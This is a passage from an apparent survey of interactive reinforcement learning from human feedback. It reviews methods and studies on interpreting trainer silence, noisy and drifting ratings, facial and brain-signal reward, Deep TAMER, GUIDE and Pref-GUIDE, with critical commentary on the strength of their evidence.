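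Unexpectedly, telling people that silence would count as approval made their labels less useful than they had been without any instructions. Fatigue might explain some of the decline, because everyone had already labelled the same moves without such instructions (the researchers mirrored the videos so that they looked new). But the group told that silence meant disapproval had been through the same sequence, and their labels hardly became less useful.

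### Working out what a trainer's silence means

Trainers may mean different things by silence. Many dog trainers reward good behaviour with treats and ignore mistakes, so their silence is a mild form of disapproval. If a trainer speaks up only when something goes wrong, silence suggests approval. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, designed an algorithm that infers which kind of trainer is giving the feedback.

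Their model has three parameters. The trainer misjudges an action with probability $\varepsilon$, stays silent after an action that seems correct with probability $\mu^+$, and stays silent after one that seems wrong with probability $\mu^-$. The probability of silence is therefore

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-, \qquad P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$$

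A trainer who usually rewards correct actions and ignores wrong ones might have $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\mu^+ = 0.1$ and $\mu^- = 0.9$. The probability of silence is then 0.14 after a correct action and 0.86 after a wrong one. If the agent thought an action had an even chance of being correct, one silence should lower its estimate to 14 percent. If the trainer only punishes, the two values of $\mu$ swap, and the same silence should raise the estimate to 86 percent. The agent learns nothing from silence if $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are equal.

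The basic algorithm, SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), needs the designer to specify these parameters. Inferring-SABL (I-SABL) learns $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ during training. Where explicit rewards and punishments have already shown which action is correct, the agent can check whether the trainer tends to be silent after correct actions or after wrong ones, then use that pattern to interpret silence elsewhere. The algorithm alternates between estimating the trainer's habits and estimating the target behaviour until the estimated behaviour stops changing.

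Loftin and colleagues tested this online. A virtual dog stood in the middle of a field, and every two seconds a rat approached from one of 12 positions. The trainer had to teach the dog to run to whichever of the field's four sides the rat was coming from. The dog's choice did not affect where the next rat appeared, so each decision was independent of the others.

In two studies with volunteers, trainers rewarded correct actions but mostly ignored wrong ones in 125 of 227 sessions. They usually responded to both in 93 sessions and mainly punished in six, though the researchers had deliberately recruited some dog trainers. When paid Mechanical Turk workers trained the same virtual dog, they often responded to both correct and wrong actions in 85 percent of sessions. A designer therefore can't safely assume that silence means the same thing from every trainer.

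The first volunteer study compared SABL with two algorithms that treated feedback as +1 or −1 and chose the action with the highest average. The dog learned the correct response to all 12 positions in 53 percent of sessions with SABL, and in 17 and 19 percent with the other two. Learning from silence can't explain the difference, because this version of SABL assumed $\mu^+ = \mu^-$ and so ignored silence. SABL also counted only the last signal for each action, so a trainer who pressed the wrong button could correct the mistake at once, whereas the other two added all the signals together. The study doesn't show how much of SABL's advantage came from this difference in counting.

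The second study is a better test of learning from silence, because it compared I-SABL with the version of SABL that ignored silence. I-SABL learned all 12 responses in 50 percent of sessions, compared with 23 percent for SABL, and needed significantly fewer actions to do so. But only 26 of the 43 participants finished training at least one dog, and most of those with experience of real dogs preferred rewarding to punishing, a preference that makes silence most informative.

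Researchers simulated how misreading a trainer's silence can affect an agent's learning. The agent had to identify the right behaviour among 192 possible targets on a 15-by-15 grid, with a simulated trainer who mostly rewarded. The table shows how long this took.

| What the agent assumed about this trainer | Average steps |
|---|---|
| Mostly rewards (correct) | 65 |
| Nothing, and inferred it (I-SABL) | 69 |
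| Responds equally to right and wrong actions | 153 |
| Mostly punishes | failed in most runs |

In these simulations, an agent that had to infer the trainer's habits learned almost as well as one that knew them, while an agent that assumed the opposite habits did very badly. With a trainer who mostly punished, I-SABL needed only about 15 explicit signals because it learned mostly from the trainer's silences. The simulated trainers followed the model exactly and never changed their habits, so these results are a best case.

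In the first volunteer study, trainers changed strategy between the start and end of about 15 percent of sessions. One participant rewarded every correct response at first, then only some as the dog improved. The later silences were therefore neutral or even approving, but the model assumes that silence keeps the same meaning throughout a session. With the values in the example above, two silences outweigh one reward, so an agent that had correctly identified such a trainer's initial strategy could start to abandon behaviour the trainer was happy with. I-SABL would revise its estimate of the trainer's habits as more silences followed correct actions, but the feedback from earlier in the session would slow the revision.

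### Mistakes that repeat

I-SABL learns how often a trainer is silent, but the designer has to supply the error rate $\varepsilon$. Loftin and colleagues could measure real error rates because they knew the correct answers. About 8.5 percent of explicit signals were wrong in the volunteer studies, and 3.4 percent in one of the Mechanical Turk studies. Some participants said they had mixed up the buttons or pressed them too late. The task was very easy to understand, so error rates may be higher on tasks that trainers find confusing.

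An error rate alone doesn't show how much harm the errors will do. Two trainers can each be right 80 percent of the time when they label one of two actions, but make different kinds of errors. If the first makes random slips, the majority of 11 labels for the same action will be correct about 99 percent of the time, and more labels will help further. If the second misunderstands something and is always wrong in one-fifth of the states and always right in the rest, more labels from that trainer won't correct the errors.

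Advise would assign increasing confidence to the second trainer's mistaken labels. With $C = 0.8$, ten identical labels give odds of about a million to one, because the formula treats each label as separate evidence even though the trainer has repeated a single mistake. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that someone who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again. Their simulated teacher did this when it repeatedly criticised alternative ways to win.

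Task reward can in principle correct such mistakes, but only if the agent tries the action that the trainer wrongly rejected. If the odds against that action are a million to one, the agent will almost never try it. Gradually reducing the trainer's influence, as in action biasing, avoids this problem without requiring an estimate of the trainer's reliability.

An agent can't detect a trainer's consistent mistake from the labels alone, because it looks exactly like a correct judgement. The agent needs another source of information to check them against. Checking whether a trainer gives the same answer twice would expose slips of the finger, but a trainer with a firm misunderstanding would give the same wrong answer both times.

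Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2020) use task reward to check the feedback. Their method, REPaIR, assumes that feedback quality can depend on the state and action. A person may be confused about one part of a task, or a vision system that supplies the feedback may fail to detect objects beyond a certain distance. A single value of $C$ would make the agent rely too much on feedback in those cases and too little everywhere else. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Teachers* (2021) likewise describes an algorithm that estimates which state-action pairs receive incorrect feedback.

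Knox and Stone describe a simpler check by Sridharan, who tested it on a ball-keeping game. The agent compares the actions the human model recommends with those its own experience of the task reward favours. The more they agree, the more influence the human model gets. But early in learning, the agent's own policy is poor, so a good trainer will disagree with it and lose influence just when advice would be most valuable.

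Human feedback is most useful when task reward is rare, but an agent that relies on task reward to check the feedback then has little to check it against. If the only task reward comes at the end of a long game, the agent may need many games to discover that the trainer was wrong about one move.

Methods such as MTIRL check feedback by relying on agreement between several trainers. This works if the trainers make different mistakes, but not if a confusing instruction or camera angle has misled them all. The designer can also ask a trainer about mistakes of timing, as Zhu and colleagues did with late interventions, but the trainer must have noticed the delay and remember it.

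Labels given in similar states may also help show whether a label is correct. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, by Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, extends Advise with a neural network that treats the true answer behind each label as unknown and generalises across states. In simulated tests, it matched or outperformed the alternatives on average. In principle, such a network could discount a label that contradicts those for similar states, but it would still be misled if the teacher's misunderstanding covered all of those states.

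*CANDERE-COACH* (2024) reports successful learning in three tasks when up to 40 percent of the feedback was wrong. How hard such errors are to overcome depends on where they fall. Collecting more feedback helps if each label has an independent 40 percent chance of being wrong, because the majority of labels in every state will eventually be right, but it won't help if the same 40 percent of states always get the wrong label.

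An agent that keeps revising its estimate of a trainer's reliability also keeps changing how it responds to the same signal. Bahrpeyma lists the relationship between the adaptation speed of such signals and the learner's stability as an unresolved problem. An agent that revises its estimate too slowly keeps relying on a confused trainer, while one that revises it too quickly can end up ignoring a good trainer after a few unlucky results.

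## How the learner and the interface change the reward people give

An agent that learns from a trainer also changes how the trainer behaves, because the trainer's responses change the agent's policy and therefore the behaviour the trainer responds to next. Cobot's users gave less feedback once it was doing what they liked, and whether people praised or punished a given step by a virtual dog depended on how the dog had done before. Researchers have tried to get more or better reward by changing what the agent does or what the trainer sees on the screen.

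### Teaching an agent or judging a recording

In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues tested whether it matters that trainers know they are teaching. Students gave feedback to TAMER agents playing Tetris, which learn to predict the trainer's reward. Every agent learned from the feedback. The researchers told 27 students this, and told another 30 that they were critiquing a recording.

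Teachers and critics did not differ significantly in how much feedback they gave or how well their agents performed. Because a small study can easily miss a real difference, the researchers also calculated how strongly the data favoured "no difference" over "some difference". The odds were more than four to one for both measures, which is moderate evidence that the two roles had similar effects. Most of the researchers had expected teachers to stop giving feedback once the agent played reasonably well, while others had expected teachers to pay more attention than critics. If teachers had stopped early and critics had produced better agents, designers might have had to deceive trainers to get enough feedback.

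The instructions may have contributed to this result. Students were told to press a key whenever the agent made a good or bad move, and both groups responded so often that there was little room for a difference.

### An agent that plays badly when its trainer goes quiet

In a second experiment, Knox and colleagues told trainers to give feedback only when they felt it was necessary, and tried to design the agent to draw more feedback from them. The agent tracked how often its trainer had recently responded, giving each move five times the weight of the one before it. After a long run of responses, one move without feedback lowered this measure from 100 percent to 20 percent, and a second lowered it to 4 percent. The lower the measure, the more likely the agent was to choose a move it rated as bad.

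Of the 79 trainers, 19 had an ordinary agent that always took its best move, 30 had the reactive agent, and 30 had an agent that misbehaved on a schedule copied from someone in the reactive group, whatever its own trainer did. Comparing the last two groups could show whether any effect came from bad play in general or from bad play that followed the trainer's silence.

The amount of feedback did not differ significantly between the groups. The ordinary agents learned to play better than both the reactive agents (p = 0.015) and those on a copied schedule (p = 0.024). The researchers switched off the misbehaviour before testing the agents, so the difference in performance came from what the agents had learned.

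Knox and colleagues nevertheless conclude that misbehaviour can increase feedback, because when they reanalysed only the trainers whose agents regularly cleared more than ten lines, the reactive group gave feedback somewhat more often than the ordinary group (p < 0.1). But this left 16 of the 19 trainers with ordinary agents and only 10 of the 30 with reactive ones, partly because excluding one trainer also excluded the person matched to them. If only unusually diligent people could succeed with a misbehaving agent, selecting successful trainers would produce the same difference. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than later summaries suggest for the idea that people stop giving feedback when an agent is doing well and start again when it gets worse.

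The researchers offer two explanations for the poorer learning. One is that feedback on bad moves helps an agent tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, when it needs to tell the best few apart. The other is that trainers may have become frustrated and judged moves less carefully. They suggest distinguishing between these explanations by replacing all the human feedback with labels from one fixed rule. If the agents that misbehaved still learned less, the cause would be the moves and not the trainers.

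### Showing the agent's uncertainty or its scores

A display can affect the trainer without making the agent play worse. Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015), in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, put a bar graph above the Tetris board. One version showed how many lines the agent had cleared in each game, and another showed how uncertain it was about its current move. Trainers trained the agent at home, as often as they liked for a week, and the analysis covers 51 of them.

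| | No graph | Past scores | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers | 16 | 16 | 19 |
| Moves trained, relative to no graph | 1 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Key presses, relative to no graph | 1 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| Lines per game after training | 927 | 1,242 | 645 |

The uncertainty graph drew by far the most feedback, but those agents had the lowest average score. The way the researchers calculated uncertainty suggests why. They measured how far the current state was from the three nearest states in which the trainer had already given feedback:

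$$U = 0.55\,d_1 + 0.30\,d_2 + 0.15\,d_3$$

Here $d_1$ is the distance to the nearest such state, $d_2$ to the second nearest and $d_3$ to the third. If all three distances are 10, the uncertainty is 10. When the trainer presses either key, the current state becomes the nearest one with feedback, at a distance of 0, and the uncertainty falls to 4.5. It falls by the same amount whether the trainer is right or wrong, so a trainer could shrink the bars by pressing keys at random.

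Li and colleagues think the graph distracted trainers in this way, and they sum up both results with the management saying "you get what you measure". Their simulations show that such distraction could harm learning. In the uncertainty group, trainers who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire produced worse agents (r = −0.73), as one might expect if they were trying to relieve the agent's apparent confusion. But the researchers tested 24 correlations, so this one may be a coincidence.

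The evidence about the amount of feedback is much stronger than the evidence about learning, because Tetris scores vary so much that the differences in lines cleared could easily be due to chance. A different measure of uncertainty might have worked better. Sophie's gaze, for example, had shown people which choices the robot was unsure about, and they gave more of their advice at those moments.

### Competing with other trainers

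Scores may motivate people more when they can compare them with other people's. Li, Hung and colleagues (2014) studied 85 people who trained Tetris agents on Facebook (*Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents*). Some saw a leaderboard that ranked their agent against those of friends and other users, while others saw only their own agent's scores. People with a leaderboard trained for longer and gave feedback on more moves, and their agents played better.

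Some trainers also received Facebook notifications about their ranking when they were away from the game. These raised the average training time but lowered the median, so they probably made a few people train much more. It is unclear whether they helped the agents. The 2014 paper reports no further improvement in performance, while *Social interaction for efficient agent learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2017) reports that notifications did improve learning. The later article also considers a different way of scoring the agents, which may explain some of the disagreement.

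Trainers who more often moved the mouse over the leaderboard had better agents. That doesn't show that looking at it helped, because people whose agents rank highly have more reason to look.

*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* describes a larger test of competition, at a science museum in Amsterdam. Visitors aged 6 to 72 came in groups of up to four, usually families or friends. Each person had 15 minutes to train a TAMER agent to play Infinite Mario, a version of Super Mario Bros. Everyone could see their own agent's past scores, and some groups also saw a leaderboard of their members' names and scores. The researchers kept the data from 498 of the 561 participants.

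The leaderboard improved the agents' performance, and helped the best trainers most, but it didn't significantly increase the number of moves on which people gave feedback. Competition may therefore have made people judge Mario's moves more carefully, although the researchers did not measure this directly.

### A robot with a cute face

People tend to give more positive than negative reward, and a likeable robot might make the imbalance worse. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) tested this in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, a pilot study with 14 people. They used a tablet attached to a robot to give it two faces, one with small eyes near the top and one with larger eyes lower down, like a baby's. For each face, participants watched four recordings of the robot trying to pick up a soft toy and put it in the right place. Two attempts succeeded and two clearly failed.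 Participants could press a key for praise or criticism at any time.

Participants rated the second face as cuter, at 4.0 out of 5 compared with 2.8. On average, they gave it 2.65 positive signals for every negative one, compared with 1.71 for the plainer face. The difference is in the predicted direction but not statistically significant, even with a one-tailed test (p = 0.061). So cuteness may increase the bias towards praise, but a much larger study would have to confirm it. The robot in the recordings wasn't learning, so the study couldn't test whether the extra praise would do any harm.

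Eggers and colleagues also propose a version of TAMER that randomly turns some praise into punishment if a trainer keeps praising bad actions. It uses task reward to identify bad actions, so the method can't be used when the trainer is the only source of reward.

### Whether people can tell that their feedback helped

Trainers can adapt to an agent only if they notice how it has changed. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) asked 280 people to improve an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid and had to avoid lava. Instead of giving reward, participants corrected the agent by choosing the action they would have preferred at any step. After each of five rounds, the program picked the ready-made policy that best matched their corrections. Most participants then watched the old and new policies side by side and decided which to keep.

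In a group that had to accept every update, only 65 percent of updates improved the agent's average score over 18 boards. The researchers had warned participants that updates could make the agent worse, but many still assumed their feedback had helped. When the old and new policies played on the board where the person had just given corrections, people recognised a harmful update only 42.0 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. This rose to 72.7 percent when the policies played on a board where their scores differed most.

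People who saw the original board were better at spotting improvements on that board and felt that the demonstration showed more clearly how their feedback had changed the agent. In live training, a person often watches the agent repeat the situation they have just commented on, so they may not notice if the agent improves there but gets worse elsewhere.

Solomon and colleagues used the game's scoring formula to find the most revealing board, but interactive shaping has no such formula. A designer could instead look for situations where the old and new policies choose different actions, though this would also find differences that don't matter.

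### Reading reward from a trainer's face

All these methods depend on people pressing keys, and people get tired of it. In the museum study, feedback rose at first and then fell sharply. The researchers therefore filmed the trainers to test whether a program could infer the same judgements from their faces.

Only the key presses trained Mario during the experiment, but the researchers told some visitors that their facial expressions would also count as reward, positive for happy faces and negative for sad ones. They then took the video from one second before each key press to one second after, and trained a neural network to predict from it which key the person had pressed. They tested the network on people who were not in the training data. Guessing would have been right about half the time.

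| Correct predictions | No leaderboard | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Told to use keys only | 66% | 73% |
| Told that expressions would count too | 70% | 78% |

People moved their faces more when they thought their expressions mattered and when they were competing. The predictions were least accurate for people who were only training the agent and had no reason to exaggerate, though these are the people whose effort a designer would most like to save.

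To test whether agents could learn from such predictions, the researchers replayed the recorded sessions to new agents, with the network's guess in place of each key press. In three of the four groups, the agents did only slightly better than agents given random feedback. In the group with 78 percent accuracy, agents scored about 10 points, compared with about 20 for agents that received the correct sign every time. Finishing a level is worth 100 points, so even agents given the correct sign usually failed to finish.

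Part of the problem was that the network predicted only whether feedback was positive or negative, not how strong it was. Once Mario could run to the right, many trainers tried to teach it something harder, such as collecting mushrooms, and its score dropped. Agents that learned from the full strength of the key presses recovered, but agents that learned only from the sign of the feedback did not. The researchers suggest predicting a number instead of a sign.

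The test also avoided the hardest part of reading faces. The key presses already marked when the trainer was making a judgement, so the network only had to classify it. Without them, a program would also have to detect whether an expression was about Mario, since a museum visitor, for example, may be smiling at something a relative has just said. The new agents also learned from recordings, so no trainer could frown in response when the program misread a smile.

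A smaller experiment did use faces live. According to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Veeriah and colleagues had one well-trained user teach a system to select a grip, and reading the user's face reduced the explicit feedback the system needed. Reading one practised user's face is much easier than reading faces in a room full of families.

### Reading reward from a trainer's brain

Poole and Lee distinguish deliberate feedback from social cues, such as expressions and tone of voice, and from biological signals, which people produce largely without meaning to. Their main example of a biological signal is the *error-related potential*, a change in the brain's electrical activity when someone makes or notices a mistake. Electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp, records a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds after the mistake and a positive one at 200 to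 500 milliseconds.

The response is quick and needs no decision to press anything, so in principle it is easier to match to the right action than a key press is. But a program has to look for it at the right time. This is simple if a robot makes one distinct move at a time, and much harder if an arm is moving continuously and a person gradually realises that it is heading for an obstacle.

In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used such signals to train a simulated arm to move a can past obstacles. Their program estimated the probability $p$ that a person had perceived an error, and gave the arm a reward of $1-p$ in addition to a task reward based on success and collisions. For most people, the program classified 70 to 90 percent of the brain responses correctly. By the end of training, the arm succeeded in 39 percent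 of attempts, compared with none when it had the task reward alone and 54 percent when the researchers added a hand-designed reward for following a good path.

Such error rates matter more as an agent improves. Suppose a decoder is right 80 percent of the time, both when the person has seen an error and when they haven't. If half of an agent's 100 moves are mistakes, the decoder correctly reports 40 and raises 10 false alarms. If only 10 moves are mistakes, the same decoder correctly reports 8 and raises 18 false alarms, so more than two-thirds of the punishments are undeserved.

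The designer can limit the damage by giving the signal less weight. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) changed the brain reward to $0.5 - p$, so that a completely uncertain reading added nothing, and tested different weights on another simulated arm task. The arm succeeded in 22 percent of attempts without the signal, 37 percent with a weight of 0.3, and 14 percent with a weight of 0.5. It also had the fewest collisions with the highest weight, and the researchers suspect that noisy punishment had made it too cautious.

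In both experiments, the brain signals came from older recordings of 12 people watching a robot do something else, and nobody watched the arm itself. The second paper describes feeding these recordings to the decoder in sequence, but doesn't explain how the researchers matched them to the arm's movements. A recorded response gives no information about a movement unless someone has matched it to a similar event. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how much noise a learner can tolerate than about whether people can train a robot this way.

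With a live observer, it would also be harder to tell what a response was about. A trainer who presses a key has decided to comment on the agent, but an observer's brain may produce an error response when the robot does something sensible that the person didn't expect. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency*, had people watch movement through a maze while receiving feedback by sight, sound and touch. They note that brain responses are decoded less accurately when the senses receive conflicting feedback.

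The main benefit of taking reward from brain signals is that the person has less to do. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) used light to measure changes in blood oxygen in the brains of people who were only watching an agent, and could use these measurements to distinguish levels of the agent's performance. These people reported less mental effort than people who played the games themselves. But playing is much more work than pressing a key now and then, so the comparison probably overstates how much effort a trainer would save. The trainer would also have to wear the equipment.

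*Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) proposes a method that needs the equipment only for an initial period of recording. A neural network learns to predict the brain's response from images of the scene, and its predictions become part of the reward for a driving agent. The agent can then practise as long as it needs without anyone watching. But the trainer no longer responds to what the agent does, so no one is there to object if it finds a bad way of driving that the network's predictions wrongly reward.

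## Live feedback for agents that learn from images

The first TAMER agents received short lists of numbers that their designers had chosen. An agent that learns from a camera or a game screen receives far more numbers, and few of them mean anything by themselves. In Atari Bowling, two successive greyscale screens of 160 by 160 pixels make 51,200 numbers. A linear reward model needs one weight per number for each of the game's four actions, or about 205,000 weights. A trainer who presses a key every second or so supplies roughly 1,000 signals in a quarter of an hour, and in the museum study people's feedback had already dropped sharply by then.

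More signals wouldn't fix the linear model, because it weighs each pixel independently of the others, and whether the ball should curve upwards depends on the ball's position relative to the pins. A neural network can learn such combinations, but networks that learned Atari games from the score needed tens of millions of video frames, and nobody will watch an agent for that long.

### Deep TAMER

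In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) trained much of the agent's network before the human trainer gave any feedback. They let an agent play bowling at random and used the resulting screens to train an *autoencoder*, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses the screens into 100 numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the screens from those numbers, which works only if the encoder has kept the important details. This stage needs no human judgement. The researchers then fixed the encoder's 76,035 parameters, so the trainer's feedback was needed only to train a network of about 2,000 parameters that predicts the human reward for each action from the 100 numbers.

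Deep TAMER also reuses each signal, whereas the original TAMER learned from it only once. It stores every signal with the screens and actions the signal might refer to, and trains on random samples from this store every 10 steps, or about half a second. New signals arrive only about every 25 steps. Each new signal also causes an immediate update, so the trainer can see its effect. But the store keeps every signal, so if trainers become stricter, their new signals have to outweigh all their earlier, more generous ones.

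Trainers tended to wait until they had seen how many pins fell, so their signals came two to four seconds after the throw. Deep TAMER therefore credits a signal to everything the agent did between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. This window worked better than the reaction-time curve from the first TAMER papers.

Nine people each played two games of bowling, practised training for 10 minutes, and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. The agents' average score passed the trainers' average after seven minutes, and by the end it exceeded a professional games tester's. Six of the nine agents outscored their trainers, and the other three at least matched theirs. Nine more people trained agents with the original TAMER on the same pixels, but those agents learned nothing useful.

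People can evidently teach a game better than they play it, at least when they are beginners and the result of each throw is obvious within seconds. The researchers tested only bowling, and the 15 minutes do not include training the encoder. In the comparison with TAMER, they changed the network, the encoder and the reuse of feedback at once. Testing a linear model using the encoder's 100 numbers would have shown whether the encoder alone was enough.

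Deep TAMER's result was impressive because reinforcement-learning programs of the time scored between 35 and 70 out of 270 at this game after days of training. By 2024, Deep TAMER had become the baseline for a newer system, GUIDE.

### GUIDE: a rating for every decision

Zhang and colleagues designed GUIDE for agents that choose from a continuous range of actions, such as any point on a map. Deep TAMER would need changes to do this because it compares the predicted rewards of a few separate actions. GUIDE also replaces the keys with a mouse. The trainer moves the pointer over a window to give a rating between −1 and 1, and the program reads the rating at every decision. This removes the need to interpret missing feedback, although a trainer who looks away presumably keeps sending the last rating.

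GUIDE assumes that ratings arrive after a fixed delay, so it shifts each one back by two seconds in bowling and one second in the other tasks. The researchers chose these values by trying the system themselves. GUIDE then adds the rating to the task reward, and a standard algorithm called DDPG learns to maximise the discounted sum. Knox and Stone had found this kind of addition less effective than using human reward to influence the choice of action, but Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the two methods.

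While the trainer rates the agent, a second network learns to predict the ratings from what the agent sees and does. After ten minutes the trainer leaves, and this network supplies the ratings for another ten minutes.

The 50 participants had no prior knowledge of the algorithms or the tasks. In bowling, the agent chose where to release the ball, when to start curving it and in which direction. In the treasure and hide-and-seek tasks, it saw only the parts of a maze it had explored, viewed from above.

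All the methods did about equally well at bowling. In the mazes, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 percent higher than that of DDPG trained on the task reward alone, and GUIDE reached DDPG's level in half the training time. It also beat a version of Deep TAMER that the researchers had updated for continuous actions, by up to 40 percentage points on average across all 50 trainers.

The comparison with DDPG is more informative because the two agents used the same learning algorithm and differed only in the added ratings. The Deep TAMER agents received no task reward, learned myopically and received separate positive and negative signals instead of ratings on a continuous scale. Any of these differences could explain their lower scores, so the experiment does not show that continuous ratings are better than key presses.

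The ratings seem to have helped mainly by making the agent explore. After two minutes of feedback, GUIDE agents were uncovering the treasure maze faster than DDPG agents, but by the end of training both explored at a similar rate. A hand-written reward for exploring and then approaching the target did better than GUIDE. A trainer is therefore most useful when nobody has written such a reward, though writing one was not difficult for these mazes.

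### Which trainers did best

Before training, the participants took six short tests, which included mentally rotating shapes, finding pieces that fit together, predicting where a moving ball would go and clicking when the screen changed colour. People with higher scores trained better agents. Mental rotation and fitting pieces together were the strongest predictors overall, while quick reactions were associated with success at hide-and-seek. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people with quick reactions timed their ratings to line up more closely with the moves they were judging, which is plausible when the program assumes the same delay for everyone.

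The strength of the overall link is unclear because the paper reports a correlation of 7.522, and a correlation cannot be greater than 1. The reported p-value of 0.001 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.45 for 50 people. The results also don't show that spatial ability itself makes someone a better trainer, since attentive people would probably have done better at both the tests and the training.

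### A model in the trainer's place

The network that replaces the trainer has to predict ratings for behaviour the trainer never rated, because the agent keeps changing after the trainer leaves. Zhang and colleagues give examples where the network's predictions for new attempts are sensible. But they don't compare GUIDE with an agent that had the same ten minutes of human ratings and then continued with task reward alone. Some of the improvement in the second ten minutes may therefore come from extra practice rather than the network.

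A replacement model can learn from fewer signals if each one carries more information. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) trained a network on hints such as "more to the left" to predict the direction and size of the correction. The network then adjusted the agent's actions in every second episode while the agent learned from a task reward. In simulated billiards, 500 to 1,000 hints reduced the training needed by about a third, and the same speed-up required five times as many good-or-bad labels. A navigation task required almost ten times as many labels as hints.

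Programs with access to the right answer supplied the hints in these comparisons, although the researchers also used human hints to train a navigation policy for a real four-legged robot. The agents learned from ball positions and laser distance readings, so the label counts may not hold for agents that learn from camera images.

### When the trainer's scale drifts

The consistency of a trainer's ratings limits how well a model can imitate them. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) measured this consistency in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* by showing 90 people 100 short clips of a robot trying to press a button, then showing them the same clips again without saying that they were repeats. Half the participants judged each clip as good or bad, and the other half rated it from 0 to 10.

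| | Good or bad | 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer both times | 76% | 25% |
| Answers within 2 points | – | 78% |
| People whose ratings changed significantly | 15 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| People whose average rose noticeably | 23 | 25 |
| People whose average fell noticeably | 10 | 16 |

The robot behaved identically in both halves, so any change in the feedback came from the people. More of them became generous than strict. These results suggest that people can become more generous or stricter even when the agent doesn't change, whereas researchers usually expect trainers to become stricter as an agent improves.

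Yu and colleagues then used the recorded feedback to train TAMER agents. Raw ratings from 0 to 10, with 5 subtracted, produced slightly worse agents on average than good-or-bad labels. The researchers therefore developed a filter called STEADY, which sorts a person's ratings into a high group and a low group and gives more weight to ratings far from the boundary. A 6 from someone who usually gives 8 or 9 can then count as criticism. Agents trained with STEADY scored on average 4.2 points higher than those trained with good-or-bad labels, on a scale from −50 to 14.

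A simpler correction, which counted a rating as good if it was above the average of the person's last 20 ratings, did worst of all. It adapts quickly to drift, but when a robot does everything right for a while, about half of its good moves will still get ratings below the recent average.

### From ratings to comparisons: Pref-GUIDE

Ji and Chen also found inconsistent ratings when they re-examined the data from GUIDE's 50 trainers. Clips from different times in a session often had very different ratings even when they looked almost identical. The inconsistency could reflect drifting standards or carelessness. Ji and Chen assume that a trainer's standards stay roughly constant for a few seconds, so their method, Pref-GUIDE, compares only ratings that are close together in time.

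An invented example shows why this can help. Suppose a trainer always rates exploring 0.4 higher than standing still, but gradually lowers all ratings by 0.6. The agent mostly stands still early in training and mostly explores later.

| | Early rating | Late rating | Share of clips that are early | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | 0.6 | 0.0 | 10% | 0.06 |
| Standing still | 0.2 | −0.4 | 90% | 0.14 |

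A model that fits the ratings directly, like GUIDE's, will learn that standing still is better than exploring, because the agent did most of its standing still while the trainer was rating generously. If the model instead learns by comparing ratings given within a few seconds of each other, it will learn that exploring is better, because exploring is rated higher both early and late.

Pref-GUIDE takes ten consecutive clips, which cover five seconds, and compares every pair, giving 45 comparisons. The higher-rated clip in each pair counts as the preferred one. If the ratings differ by less than 5 percent of the scale, the pair counts as a tie, so that a slight movement of the mouse doesn't become a preference. The method then moves forward by one clip and compares the next set of ten. Ten minutes of training yields about 1,200 ratings and over 10,000 different pairs, although the pairs add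 no information to the ratings.

A reward model $r$ then learns to predict the winner, with the probability that clip $A$ beats clip $B$ given by

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If $A$'s predicted reward is 0.4 higher than $B$'s, $A$ should win about 60 percent of the time. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change this percentage, so a slow rise or fall in the trainer's ratings has little effect.

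But comparisons don't help if the trainer's order of preference changes. Ji and Chen give the example of someone who rewards exploration at first and penalises it later, when they expect the agent to head for its goal. If heading for the goal is the only thing the trainer now prefers to exploring, the comparisons remain consistent. If the trainer also prefers something they used to rank below exploring, the early and late comparisons contradict each other, and the model has to average them.

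Comparisons do not determine the overall level of reward, so the learned reward could also outweigh the mazes' penalty for each step unless the designer limits it.

### Combining 50 trainers

Ji and Chen call the method described so far Pref-GUIDE Individual, and it gives each trainer a separate model. Pref-GUIDE Voting compares each pair of clips using all 50 models. If 30 score $A$ higher, 10 score $B$ higher and 10 show no clear difference, $A$ gets 30 votes plus half of the remaining 10, or 70 percent of the total. A final reward model learns from these percentages, so a narrow majority counts for less than a near-unanimous one.

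Ji and Chen took the GUIDE agents saved when the trainers left and continued training them with different reward models, for 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in the mazes. This compares the reward models fairly because the agents started out the same.

Pref-GUIDE Individual beat GUIDE in all three tasks when it used ratings from the 15 people who had done best on the cognitive tests. When it used ratings from all 50 trainers, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure maze. Comparing nearby ratings can correct for drift in a trainer's rating scale, but not for careless ratings. Removing either the five-second window or the ties made the agents perform worse.

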